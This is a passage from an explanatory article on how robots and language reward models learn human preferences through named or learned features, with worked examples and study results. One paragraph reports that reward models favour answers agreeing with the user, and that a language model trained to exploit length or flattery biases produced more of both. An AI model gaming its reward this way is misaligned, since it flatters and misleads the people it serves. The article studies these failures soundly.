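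Knowing who made each comparison was important for learning useful features. Barreto and colleagues also took features from a network trained without this information and fitted personal weights to them, but this worked no better than a reward with no personal weights. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at chance when given 10 of a user's comparisons as examples.

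In these tests, every user's preferences followed a weighted sum of fixed properties, as the method assumes. Barreto and colleagues made the task more realistic by using existing reward models as stand-ins for users. With 50 comparisons from each, personal weights matched or significantly beat the alternatives in most cases. But each reward model represents a group's average taste, so the experiments do not show how well the method works for real individuals.

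Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use. Their results do not support this for individual features because, as derived earlier, mixing the features and adjusting the weights would leave every prediction unchanged. The system could predict a user's choices perfectly even if none of its 32 features matched any one thing the user cared about.

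### What people give up

A system cannot use unnamed features to ask users why they preferred an answer, so it needs more comparisons instead. Users may also learn less about the system. In the driving study by Basu and colleagues, ten participants gave an average rating of 5.9 out of 7 to the statement that feature queries made the car's workings more transparent. This is only the impression of a small group, but comparisons alone give a passenger little idea of what the car is learning.

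Users also lose the ability to correct one feature at a time. Suppose the passenger from the lorry example, whose reward was s + 2d, now wants speed to count twice as much. A designer with the features s and d can change the weight on s from 1 to 2. With the features s + d and s − d, the designer has to change both weights, from 1.5 and −0.5 to 2 and 0, because changing only one would also alter how much distance counts. The designer cannot work out the right combination without knowing how the features mix speed and distance.

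Corrections to language reward models face a similar difficulty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all five reward models it tested favoured answers that agreed with the user. This bias was hard to remove with simple linear corrections because it lay along the same internal direction as the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model trained to exploit a reward model's bias towards either length or flattery produced more of both.

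Someone who can identify a spurious feature can produce training data to counteract it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs of answers, marking the one with the exaggerated feature as worse. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained even though the features had been identified.

Training on ties might correct a reward without anyone having to name its features. A tie is a pair of equally good options, each labeled as the preferred one half of the time. If the model gives the two options different scores, training on the tie reduces the difference. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of the earlier theoretical work, describes a test in which a small language model chose between hotels. Street numbers correlated with hotel ratings in the training data. When that correlation disappeared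 or reversed, a model trained in the ordinary way did badly, and one trained with ties did much better.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* how to pick the most useful ties. One of their methods selects the pairs on which the model's scores differ most, and needs no information about which features are spurious. However, they created the ties by changing a known spurious feature while leaving the rest of the answer roughly the same.

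People could instead say when two options are equally good. A car could show its passenger pairs of drives that it scores very differently, and learn from the pairs the passenger considers equal. The passenger would not have to name the spurious feature, but the car would still have to find pairs that differ in it, and the passenger would have to judge them accurately.

Checking the reward before use is also harder. An engineer reading a reward with named features might notice that it gives a robot arm a higher score for spinning its joints. Without names, the obvious check is how well the reward predicts new comparisons, but the failed rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments scored between 92.8% and 97.6% on this check.

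A better check is to let a robot practise in simulation and watch what it does. Anyone can see that a spinning arm is not reaching its target, and people could help correct the reward by comparing the new behaviour with better alternatives. But this finds only errors that affect behaviour in the situations tested. For example, the problem with the earlier feature that measured how small other vehicles look could go unnoticed in every simulated drive without a motorcycle.

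## Can people teach a robot features they already understand?

Unnamed features cause difficulties because a network builds them first and somebody then has to work out what they measure. Starting with a concept a person already has, such as closeness to a laptop, could avoid this. The person gives examples until a network learns to measure that concept. They then know what the feature means before it has a weight, and the robot can ask about it by name.

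Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, developed this approach to teaching features for a robot arm that carries a cup across a table. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended it to let people teach every feature of a reward from scratch. Their baseline was a deep network that struggled to learn several features at once from demonstrations.

### Feature traces

Bobu and colleagues have people teach a robot a feature through feature traces, which are sequences of states along which the feature's value only falls. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, then does the same in other directions and from other heights. Asking people directly for the feature's value in each situation would be less practical, because the network would need a great many of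 these numbers and people are bad at giving them precisely.

The feature is a small neural network φ(s), whose input s lists the positions of the arm's joints and of nearby objects. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of states, with feature values in place of rewards:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Here s ≻ s′ means that s has the higher feature value. Within a trace, each state should have a higher value than every later one, which gives the ordering loss:

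L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′), with the sum running over every pair in which s comes before s′ in the same trace.

A trace of n + 1 states yields n(n + 1)/2 of these pairs. In the reward-learning experiments, the average trace had 31 states, which gives 465 pairs, or 4,650 for ten traces. These counts overstate how much the person has taught, because the 30 pairs of neighbouring states in a trace already imply the other 435.

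The ordering loss does not link one trace to another. For that, Bobu and colleagues assume that people start each trace where the feature is highest and end it where the feature is lowest. All the starts should therefore have the same value, and so should all the ends:

L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)], where the sum runs over every pair of starts and every pair of ends.

For one pair, this loss is lowest, at 1.39, when the network gives both states the same value, and it rises to 1.63 if the values differ by 1. Ten traces yield only 90 such pairs, so the ordering pairs could easily outweigh them. Training minimises L_ord + λL_equiv. The 2022 experiments set λ to 10 and added extra copies of the start and end pairs.

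Traces show the order of the states but not how far apart their values should be. Suppose closeness to the laptop falls evenly from 1 above the laptop to 0 at 30 centimetres, so it is 0.5 at 15 centimetres. The square of this feature puts the states in the same order and has the same values at the starts and ends of the traces, but it is 0.25 at 15 centimetres. With a weight of −10, passing the laptop at that distance would lower the reward by 5 under the original feature and by 2.5 under its square. People can reduce this ambiguity by starting a trace partway and giving the feature's value there as a percentage, but that brings back some of the numerical labelling that traces were meant to avoid.

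### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot that already has some features needs a way to determine when to ask for a new one. Bobu and colleagues use the rationality coefficient β for this. When a person's behaviour fits no reward that the robot can build from its features, the best-fitting β is low. A low β may mean that the robot lacks the feature the person is acting on, although it is usually interpreted as a sign that the person is behaving erratically.

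Suppose the robot knows only the height of the cup and whether it is upright, and it is about to carry coffee over a laptop. Its user pushes the arm aside. The robot estimates β from how efficient the push was:

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²)

Here a is the user's push and a\* is the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A sideways push changes neither height nor tilt, so a\* is zero. If the push has a size of 5, the denominator is 25 and β is low. Suppose the user had instead pushed the cup down towards the table with the same force, and a\* had a size of 4.9. The denominator would then be about 1, and β would be about 25 times higher.

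If β falls below a threshold, the robot stops and asks for feature traces. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero. It then uses the original push, which it could not explain without that feature, to update its estimate of how much the laptop matters.

The test can give a false alarm. A user who meant to lower the cup but accidentally shoved it sideways also produces a low β, so the robot will ask to be taught a feature even though none is missing. The test can also overlook a missing feature. If the robot already has a feature for distance to a person, and pushing the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from that person, the push will look efficient. The robot will then put more weight on distance to the person and never ask about the laptop.

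The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* could name the feature it was unsure about because that feature was on its list, and in the user study the explanation always identified the right one. A robot with a missing feature cannot name it and can only ask the user to teach the feature that prompted the push. Bobu and colleagues think it fair to assume that the user knows what they were trying to correct. That assumption is easier to accept for a push than for a stated reason, since someone who grabs a robot's arm to save a laptop is acting on purpose. But training uses only the traces, so somebody has to record the word "laptop" if the robot is to use it in a later question.

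### Lessons from experts and novices

An expert who knew how the algorithm worked taught a real robot arm six features: height above the table, tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop placed where it had not been in training, closeness to a person (with more clearance in front than at the sides), and being above or between two objects. For each feature, Bobu and colleagues compared the learned values with the true ones in 10,000 positions, many far from the traces.

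With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones, and four traces were enough for height and for the laptop in its usual place. The last feature was the hardest, and the network learned roughly which area to avoid but not the finer shape. When Bobu and colleagues reduced the network's input from 27 numbers to the nine it needed, it learned the finer shape too.

The novices were 12 people from a university campus, 11 of them men and all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After a video, a manual and ten minutes of practice, they gave ten traces for each of three features: height, the laptop and the person. The features learned from their traces had much smaller errors than untrained networks. The errors were not significantly larger than the expert's (p = 0.096), but 12 people are too few to show that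 novices teach as well as experts.

The experimenters chose the features, explained them and showed participants a three-dimensional picture of the correct values. The study therefore tested whether people can teach a concept that someone has just defined for them. Teaching their own idea of a comfortable distance could be harder, because they would have no picture of the correct values to refer to.

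Bobu and colleagues then built rewards on the taught features and compared them with the rewards from the deep network. In one set of tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third, while in the other it started with none and had to learn up to three.

| Features to learn | Who taught them | Error in the reward, compared with the deep network |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | Smaller (p < 0.0001) |
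| One missing feature | Novices, simulated arm | Smaller (p < 0.0001) |
| All features | Expert, real arm | Smaller (p < 0.0001) |
| All features | Novices, simulated arm | No significant difference |

The deep network always learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, so the comparisons with novices favoured it. That makes the second result stronger and the last one harder to interpret. Bobu and colleagues suspect the mouse contributed to the last result, because it makes distances in three dimensions hard to judge. Several participants complained about it. The number of taught features probably matters too. A robot that lacks one feature can rely on accurate versions of the others, while a robot that starts with none has to weigh several inaccurate features against each other.

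Better training might help novices. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) found that guidance improved novices' demonstrations, even on tasks they had not been trained on. The novices demonstrated whole skills, so it is unclear whether training would improve feature traces as much.

The effort also grows with the number of features. At ten traces each, the seven driving features that Basu and colleagues wrote by hand would take 70 traces, before the car learned any weights. But weights change more often than features. Once a household has taught its robot about the laptop, it can reuse that feature for coffee, soup and every other task in which spills matter. Each new reward may then need only a few demonstrations, as when Bobu and colleagues used one to three with expert features.

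### Has the network learned the intended concept?

A person who gives ten traces around a laptop has a concept in mind, but the network receives only numbers. If the laptop never moves, closeness to the laptop and closeness to that spot on the table have the same value in every trace. The network could learn the spot instead of the laptop and still pass a test with the laptop in the same place. If someone moved the laptop to the other end of the table, the robot would avoid the empty spot and carry coffee over the laptop. If its user then gave "the laptop" as the reason for a preference, the robot would put more weight on avoiding the empty spot.

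To teach a feature that depends on the laptop's position, Bobu and colleagues had to give traces with the laptop in several positions, and they collected 40 traces instead of 20. The teacher therefore has to anticipate what could vary and include that variation in the traces. Someone who understands what "close to the laptop" means may not realise that the robot needs examples with the laptop in different places.

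Other coincidences are harder to notice. When the hand moves away from the laptop, the elbow and shoulder move too, and the network can use their positions instead of the hand's. A full description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, and networks trained on it often learned such spurious correlations. Even with 36 numbers, the features for the person and for the moved laptop were clearly worse than when the network received only positions. Bobu and colleagues tried having the robot train one network on positions and another on orientations, then keep whichever better predicted traces it was not trained on. The robot chose correctly about 85% of the time, but its wrong choices made the feature worse. They left camera images, which contain far more numbers, to future work. Their networks were small and trained from scratch, so a large pretrained vision model might need fewer traces.

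The person can at least check the result. Bobu and colleagues suggest showing people the learned feature, or behaviour that it produces, and letting them accept or reject it. Some people may be able to tell how well they taught. Participants whose features were better than average on all three tasks were more certain, before they saw any result, that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). Another suggestion is to test whether the new feature explains the push that prompted the lesson. This would detect a useless feature, but it could not show whether the robot had learned about the laptop or the spot on the table, because both explain the push equally well. To find out, the person could move the laptop and look at the feature again.

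### Concepts that are hard to demonstrate

Distance is unusually easy to teach by moving a robot's arm. Bobu and colleagues expect more trouble with slowing down near objects, because it is less obvious which traces would be informative, and with strict limits, because the value jumps instead of falling gradually. They also doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. A passenger might start a trace in a very uncomfortable state, but would then have to make the drive steadily more comfortable, and the network would have to identify which of the many changes mattered.

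The method also learns only features of a single state, not of actions. Harsh braking, the passenger's complaint in an earlier example, is an action, so a car whose state includes only positions, headings and speeds could not learn it from traces, however well the passenger demonstrated it.

People may also be unable to divide what they care about into separate concepts. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, therefore show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike, a question that can be answered without separating those concepts. Two ways of carrying a mug can look different and still seem alike to someone who notices that both stay low over the table and far from the laptop. The answers should reveal which aspects of behaviour matter to people and which they ignore.

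The network turns each trajectory ξ into a list of features φ(ξ). The distance between two trajectories is the squared length of the difference between their lists:

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

If the person judges A and B most alike and C the odd one out, training applies the triplet loss

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0)

which is zero once C is further from A than B is, by at least the margin α. The same loss applies with A and B exchanged, because neither is the natural reference point. The robot learns all the features together in this way, then learns each user's reward on top of them from ordinary comparisons.

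Bobu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world and with a simulated arm, where each trajectory had 2,037 numbers. In both, a simulated person judged similarity by four features that the robot did not receive. The representation learned from these judgments matched the four features better than representations learned without human input or from input meant to teach whole rewards. Rewards built on it also worked better in new situations.

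With real people, the benefit was still statistically significant but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues blame this partly on an interface that made trajectories hard to compare. Some participants also struggled to trade off the features against each other. Three drives show why:

| Drive | Speed | Distance to other cars |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

A and B have the same speed, and A and C keep the same distance. A passenger who cares more about speed will call A and B most alike, while one who cares more about distance will choose A and C. The answer depends on how much each feature matters to the passenger, but the method is meant to learn features that people with different preferences can share.

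The features that SIRL learns cannot be named individually, because the training loss depends only on distances between trajectories, and rotating the features leaves those distances unchanged, as it did for the two lorry drives. Similarity answers still reveal more about the features than comparisons do. With seven features, perfect similarity answers reduce the number of free parameters from 49 to 21. But the features can still be rotated or reflected, and one rotation is enough to leave no single feature in the network that matches "speed".

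A designer could teach a feature with a known meaning by asking which two drives are most alike in speed. But somebody would have to think of speed first, which similarity queries were meant to make unnecessary.

### Learning why people interrupt

People may find it easier to say what is wrong with a robot's behaviour than to list in advance what they care about. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025), a user stops a robot that is making a mistake, and the robot learns a feature that explains the failure and uses it to correct its behaviour. *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* (Botti, 2024) adds that the robot gives the user its explanation of the failure in terms that people can understand.

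The understandable terms come from users. In an earlier plan for the project, *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues (2024) had 13 people watch a robot load a dishwasher, put away bleach, sweep up pretend glass and cut play-dough cookies. The participants' explanations could be reduced to three features: the orientation of an object, its position relative to other objects, and the robot's speed. The team planned to show these features on a screen so that a larger group could interrupt the robot, pick the feature it had got wrong and demonstrate the correct behaviour.

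A network would then learn to predict the chosen feature from the time of the interruption and the paths of the robot and the objects. If a user stopped the robot while it was pointing a knife at them, the network might predict that the knife's orientation was wrong. The predicted feature becomes an extra input to a second network, which chooses the robot's actions by imitating the demonstrations. This method teaches the robot which of a few familiar words fits a failure, whereas a feature trace teaches it to measure something new.

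In the 2025 experiment, 48 participants watched a robot attempt household tasks. Each experienced only one version of the robot, so that one version could not affect their opinion of another. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues report that, compared with a version that had no features, adding features improved the robot's performance and participants' perceived workload, usability and trust.

This study is encouraging because it involved a robot doing chores and measured more than reward accuracy. But a comparison with no feature cannot show how much the results depend on the feature being right. People might trust a robot more simply because it responds to their complaint with an explanation. The 2024 plan contained a good test of this, a condition in which the robot deliberately names and uses the wrong feature.

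The timing of an interruption can also give information that words don't. If a user stops the robot 20 centimetres from a shelf, that suggests what distance they consider safe. However, many people in the pilot didn't interrupt until the failure could not be undone, for example after the robot had swept all the glass onto the floor. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues planned to add a warning button that people could press without stopping the robot.

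The prediction network also can't distinguish between people who interrupt in the same situation for different reasons. One person may stop the robot with the knife because of where the blade is pointing, and another because the arm is moving too fast, but the network will predict the same feature for both. If the robot then suggests orientation, the second person can object, but they may just agree, as most of Wu's annotators did when they justified answers they had rejected. Letting people choose the feature before the robot suggests one would avoid that influence, but it would add a question after every interruption.

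## Can plain language replace a fixed list of features?

Feature traces take about ten lessons per feature, and robots that learn from interruptions choose among a few features fixed beforehand. People would find it easier to say what is wrong. With a language model, a robot can act on a complaint about a laptop even if no designer thought of laptops.

In one of the two main designs, a language model turns the words into a new named feature, with code to compute it, so the reward is still a weighted sum of things people can talk about. This is meant to meet the condition that Basu and colleagues stated in 2018. The other design is meant to avoid that condition by using the words to steer a network's internal representation, whose parts never get names.

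### Features written as code

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, the forerunner of the code design. The robot starts with one feature, distance to its goal, and learns a reward from a few demonstrations. It plans the best trajectory under that reward, then gives the plan and a demonstration to the language model GPT-4o, which suggests the feature that best explains the difference between them and writes the code for it. The robot relearns the weights and repeats the process until its plan matches the demonstration.

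In tests with a simulated arm carrying coffee to new places, scores ranged from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best possible one. When the missing feature was distance to a laptop, ALGAE scored 0.90. The best alternative, in which GPT-4o wrote the features and weights without seeing demonstrations, scored 0.63. When the missing feature was distance to a person, the two scored about the same (0.66 and 0.67). ALGAE used the true features to determine when to stop, which a real robot could not do.

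The user says nothing in this process, so the features are the language model's guesses about the user. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, starts from a typed correction instead. Suppose a robot in a simulated kitchen has two features, distance to its goal and distance to the fridge, and its user types, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The language model then edits the list in three steps:

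1. **Add.** Neither feature covers the complaint, so the model proposes distance to the stove and writes the code for it.
2. **Generalise.** The model puts the intent behind the correction into words, such as avoiding burns, and looks for a property that fits it among the tags on each object. The stove and the kettle both have the tag "heat source", so the feature becomes distance to heat sources. The tag "appliance" would have included the fridge as well.
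3. **Mask.** The model considers each feature in turn and drops distance to the fridge, which has nothing to do with the task or the complaint.

The robot then learns the weights for the two remaining features from demonstrations.

The experiments compared FLEX with ALGAE, which can only add features, with a method that starts from a long list and can only mask, and with a single request to the language model for a complete new list. These are the scores for four of the seven scenarios:

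| Method | Needs adding | Needs generalising | Needs masking | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Masking only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Each single-operation method does well when its own operation is enough. But the scenarios were built around FLEX's three operations, so they cannot show whether those operations cover the mistakes that would come up in a real home.

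They also settle how broadly the user's words apply, which the words themselves leave open. The kitchen scenarios all use the same sentence about the stove, but the right response in one is to add only the stove, and in others it is to cover every heat source. The experimenters decided which response was right, but in a real home only the user would know whether the kettle counts.

The language model also made mistakes. In 105 trials of each operation by itself, it made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error, though later steps or corrections might fix some.

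A short list of named features can reveal errors that are not visible in a robot's behaviour. In one test sequence, a phone lies so close to a laptop that a robot avoiding only the laptop also avoids the phone. The user sees nothing wrong until somebody removes the laptop. Anyone who read the list beforehand would notice that it includes laptops but not phones.

In the user study, 12 participants watched the robot's current movement beside a goal movement and typed one correction at each of five stages to bring the robot closer to the goal. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, on understanding what they wanted and on avoiding unintended changes, but not on ease of use. This is good evidence that people can correct a robot in their own words when they already know what it should do. But the interface did not show the resulting features, so the study did not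 test whether people could read or recognise them.

### What the code takes for granted

FLEX can compute distance to heat sources only if another system has already found the stove, reported its position and tagged it as a heat source. In the experiments, the simulator supplied all of this information.

A failure here would be hard to notice. The code for a feature first requests every object with a given tag. If the cameras miss a laptop, or nobody has tagged it as electronic, the request returns an empty list. In the example code for the robot arm, the feature is then 0, the same value it has when the arm keeps a safe distance from every electronic device. The robot could carry coffee over the laptop without any change in its reward. The robot's feature list would still include distance to electronics, so anyone who checked it would be wrongly reassured.

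The most realistic test of this assumption ran ALGAE on Spot, a legged robot with an arm and six cameras. Peng and colleagues used existing image models to find and name the objects around it, such as a watering can, an apple and a textbook. ALGAE beat the alternatives by a wider margin than it had in simulation, because GPT-4o tended to propose features for every object in a cluttered room when it had no demonstrations to explain. But the test covered only three tasks and a handful of easily distinguished objects, and Peng and colleagues do not report how often the image models mislabelled something. *GIFT* (2026), which extends learned rewards to objects the robot has not met before, also assumes that the robot receives symbolic descriptions of objects, and warns that real descriptions might be noisy and cause failures that nobody has explored.

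Even with perfect perception, a feature's code may not measure what its name suggests. The example code that FLEX gives the language model for the simulated kitchen averages the distances to all matching objects, counting any distance above 3 squares as 3. Suppose the stove and the kettle are 3 squares apart. A robot on the stove is 0 squares from the stove and 3 from the kettle, while a robot halfway between them is 1.5 from each, so the average is 1.5 in both positions. No weight on this feature could make the robot prefer the middle to the stove. An engineer could find the problem by reading the code, but a user who knew only the name "distance to heat sources" could not.

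Finally, the language model fills gaps with common sense. According to the FLEX paper, this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A robot most needs to ask about these, because it could have guessed the others.

### Marking the inputs that matter

A language model can also help without writing any features, by marking which inputs a reward network should use. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) trained a reward network on demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The network's input was 19 numbers describing the position and rotation of the robot's gripper and the positions of the table, a laptop and a person. For each instruction, GPT-4o marked each number 1 if it was relevant and 0 if it was not. For the laptop instruction, only the positions of the gripper and the laptop should get a 1.

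Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss for fitting demonstrations:

L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|, with the sum running over every state s and every input j.

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to input j. If noise in the person's position changes the reward, training adds a penalty equal to the change, so the network learns to ignore where the person is.

Setting the irrelevant inputs to zero would be simpler, but one wrong mark would remove useful information. The softer penalty performed much better with GPT-4o's imperfect marks. When instructions were clear, GPT-4o found all the relevant inputs, but about 21% of those it marked as relevant were not. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", that share rose to 47%. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 compare each demonstration with the shortest path and work out what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions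 included the right instruction 76% of the time.

Compared with an earlier method that used language only as an extra input, Masked IRL was up to 15% better at predicting which of two trajectories was preferred, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. Most of the tests used simulated people whose preferences depended on five features. The advantage held on a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts.

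The marks make demonstrations less ambiguous, but the network still has to learn how to use the relevant inputs. For example, "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" should get identical marks because both concern the laptop's position. The features the network learns still have no names, and the method requires names for its inputs instead. GPT-4o can mark the laptop's position as relevant because the same part of the input always contains it, but in a camera image the laptop could appear in any of thousands of pixels.

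### A reason as a direction

ReCouPLe, a method from Hwang and colleagues at the University of Southern California, needs no names for the inputs either. The earlier example of the red and blue boxes came from this team. People compare two trajectories and add a reason in words, such as "the cube is larger".

A trained network, the encoder, turns each trajectory τ into a list of numbers φ(τ), called an embedding. A language model that stays fixed throughout training turns the description of the task into another list of the same length, θ, and the reason into a third, ψ (psi). The reward is

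r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ

This has the same form as the linear reward from the driving example, but the entries of φ have no names and θ comes from the wording of the task, not from the user's preferences.

ReCouPLe splits the embedding into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to r∥ alone, so that the stated reason has to account for the choice. A stricter version adds the penalty (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², which pushes the reward unrelated to the reason to be equal for the two trajectories. A looser version only requires the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥. Both versions also keep r∥ from becoming the whole reward.

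Suppose the embedding has two numbers, which happen to measure size and redness. Let ψ be (1, 0), so that the reason points towards size, and let θ be (1, 1).

| The robot picks up | φ | r∥ | r⊥ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red cube | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Small blue cube | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large blue cube | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small red cube | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the training data contain only the first two cubes, the total reward already gives the person's choice a probability of 98%, so ordinary training has little to correct. But the network relies mostly on colour and would wrongly prefer the small red cube to the large blue one. In ReCouPLe, r∥ gives the choice a probability of only 73%, and the strict penalty is 9. Training therefore increases the reward difference due to size and removes the difference due to redness, after which the network prefers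 the large cube whatever its colour.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulator where a robot picked up, placed, pushed or pulled the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward still favoured the larger cube. These are the results after training on picking and placing:

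| Training | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, comparisons only | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Both tasks, comparisons only | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, reason as an extra feature to compare | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (strict) | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (looser) | 63.3% | 80.7% |

Hwang and colleagues report accuracy up to 1.5 times as high under shifted conditions, which matches the rise from 54% to 82% in picking. Part of that gain comes from training on a second task. Against comparisons from the same two tasks, accuracy is about 1.4 times as high.

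With all four tasks, the strict version did best or tied for best on three, but it scored 86.0% on pulling, below the 90.7% for comparisons alone. The benefit was larger when the network learned from camera images. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on picking was 53.3% with comparisons alone and 96.0% with ReCouPLe. Reasons also helped when only a quarter of the comparisons included them, with a score of 78.3% on picking in the two-task setting.

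### What gives the direction its meaning?

The worked example assumed that the first number in the embedding measures size, but the formulas don't guarantee this. The language model that produces ψ processes only text, so the encoder must learn from the comparisons what to place along ψ. If the encoder learned only from picking, where the larger cube is always red, it could satisfy the whole training objective by placing redness along ψ, and the phrase "the cube is larger" would then correspond to colour instead of size.

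Training on several tasks makes this less likely. The same ψ has to account for the person choosing the red cube in picking and the blue one in placing, and size is the simplest property the two choices share. The phrase therefore works partly as a label showing that the same thing mattered in both tasks. A nonsense phrase used in both tasks might have worked just as well, but Hwang and colleagues did not try one, and they did not train ReCouPLe on a single task. The meaning of the words should matter more when people phrase the same reason differently, because a language model tends to give phrases with similar meanings similar directions. When the researchers replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases, the strict version's accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%.

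The wording also limits how much a reason can count. Substituting φ∥ into the reward gives

r∥ = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖²

and ψ · θ depends only on how the language model represents the reason and the task. If the two directions are at right angles, ψ · θ is 0 and the reason cannot affect the reward at all. This was unlikely in the cube test, where the reason and the descriptions of the tasks all contained the word "larger". It could happen if a user gave a reason with no obvious connection to the task, for example that the robot didn't startle the cat.

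A true but incomplete reason can mislead the strict version. The passenger who preferred to hang back behind the lorry would mention distance, although speed also mattered and counted against the choice. The strict penalty would then push the effect of speed towards zero. Swapping unmentioned features can cause the same error. The looser version allows speed to count, as long as distance counts for more. It did better than the strict version in a test with more varied reasons, where background colour was the spurious feature (79.3% against 71.3% on a pushing task).

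No real person gave a reason in any of these experiments. In the tests with varied reasons, the simulator's true reward was a sum of named components, such as keeping a firm grip. A program chose one component with a softmax over how much each had contributed to the preference, much as in Basu and colleagues' model, and then looked up a sentence for it in a table of 15. So although the encoder did not need a list of features, the simulated user's reasons came from one. The experiments therefore do not test whether the method can handle the reasons people give, which may be fluent but wrong.

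### Axes that people name themselves

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators watch two videos of a robot, name the aspects worth comparing, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better video on each one. Like the earlier comparisons of mushrooms on one feature at a time, this requires no credit assignment, because annotators are not asked what was responsible for a choice.

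A single network learns a separate reward for each aspect, or axis, by training on the choices for that axis with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the real-world tasks, the network was a vision-language model that received the videos and a question asking for the score on a named axis. It could therefore produce a score for any phrase, even one no designer had listed.

The robot learns to imitate past attempts while reading their scores as text, such as "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1", rather than adding the scores up. Users then ask it for high scores, and they can change what they want without retraining it. But the robot no longer learns from people's choices the trade-offs that feature weights would represent, so somebody has to choose the target scores.

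Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that set a table, plated toast with a spatula, folded shorts and put a cube in a chosen bowl. The method's average success rate was 75%. The next best method, which imitated the original demonstrations and successful attempts, reached 37%. Learning from single overall preferences reached only 34%, even though it used far more video pairs to narrow the gap in the number of labels. Each task had 20 attempts, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain, but the average difference is too large to be due to chance.

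The toast task suggests why overall preferences did so badly. One attempt might move the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People can easily say which attempt is more hygienic and which plates the toast better, but they may disagree about which is better overall. Judging several aspects of the same pair also took a little over half as much time per label.

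The axes were less open-ended than the method's name suggests. Torne and colleagues report defining them in advance for setting the table, folding the shorts and placing the cube. Only the toast task clearly used the annotators' own words. Annotators gave 41 different labels, which fell into six topics, and the robot was then trained on five axes. Two further tasks in simulation used no language. Most of the improvement therefore supports asking about several aspects separately, which a designer could also do with a fixed list.

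The cube task gives the most direct evidence that a phrase captures what people mean by it. When users asked for a high score on one of the three bowls, the robot put the cube in that bowl 81% of the time, compared with 43% for the best alternative. In one simulated task, the robot also learned to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, although all its fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. This suggests it had separated speed from the choice of peg.

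Hygiene is harder to check than the position of a cube. If the attempts with a spatula were also slower, the network could predict people's judgements of hygiene from slowness, which would be causal confusion within a single axis. A user who asked for more hygiene might then get a robot that moved the toast slowly with its fingers. Torne and colleagues selected their reward models by accuracy on held-out comparisons, which would not reveal the problem if those comparisons contained the same correlation.

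A better test would show the network fast attempts with a spatula and slow ones with fingers, then compare its hygiene scores with people's judgements. The colour swap in the ReCouPLe experiments was a test of this kind, but a program generated the reasons. People chose their own words in the toast experiment, which did not include a swap.

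## Can interpretability tools name the features in language reward models?

In the toast experiment, annotators chose the word "hygiene" first, and a network then learned to score it. Language reward models usually develop in the opposite order. A company trains a large network on people's comparisons of answers, and the score depends on thousands of unnamed internal numbers. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers respond to and what they do, and some use tools to try to name them after training. If the names were good enough, people could answer questions about features that no designer had thought to list.

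### How a sparse autoencoder works

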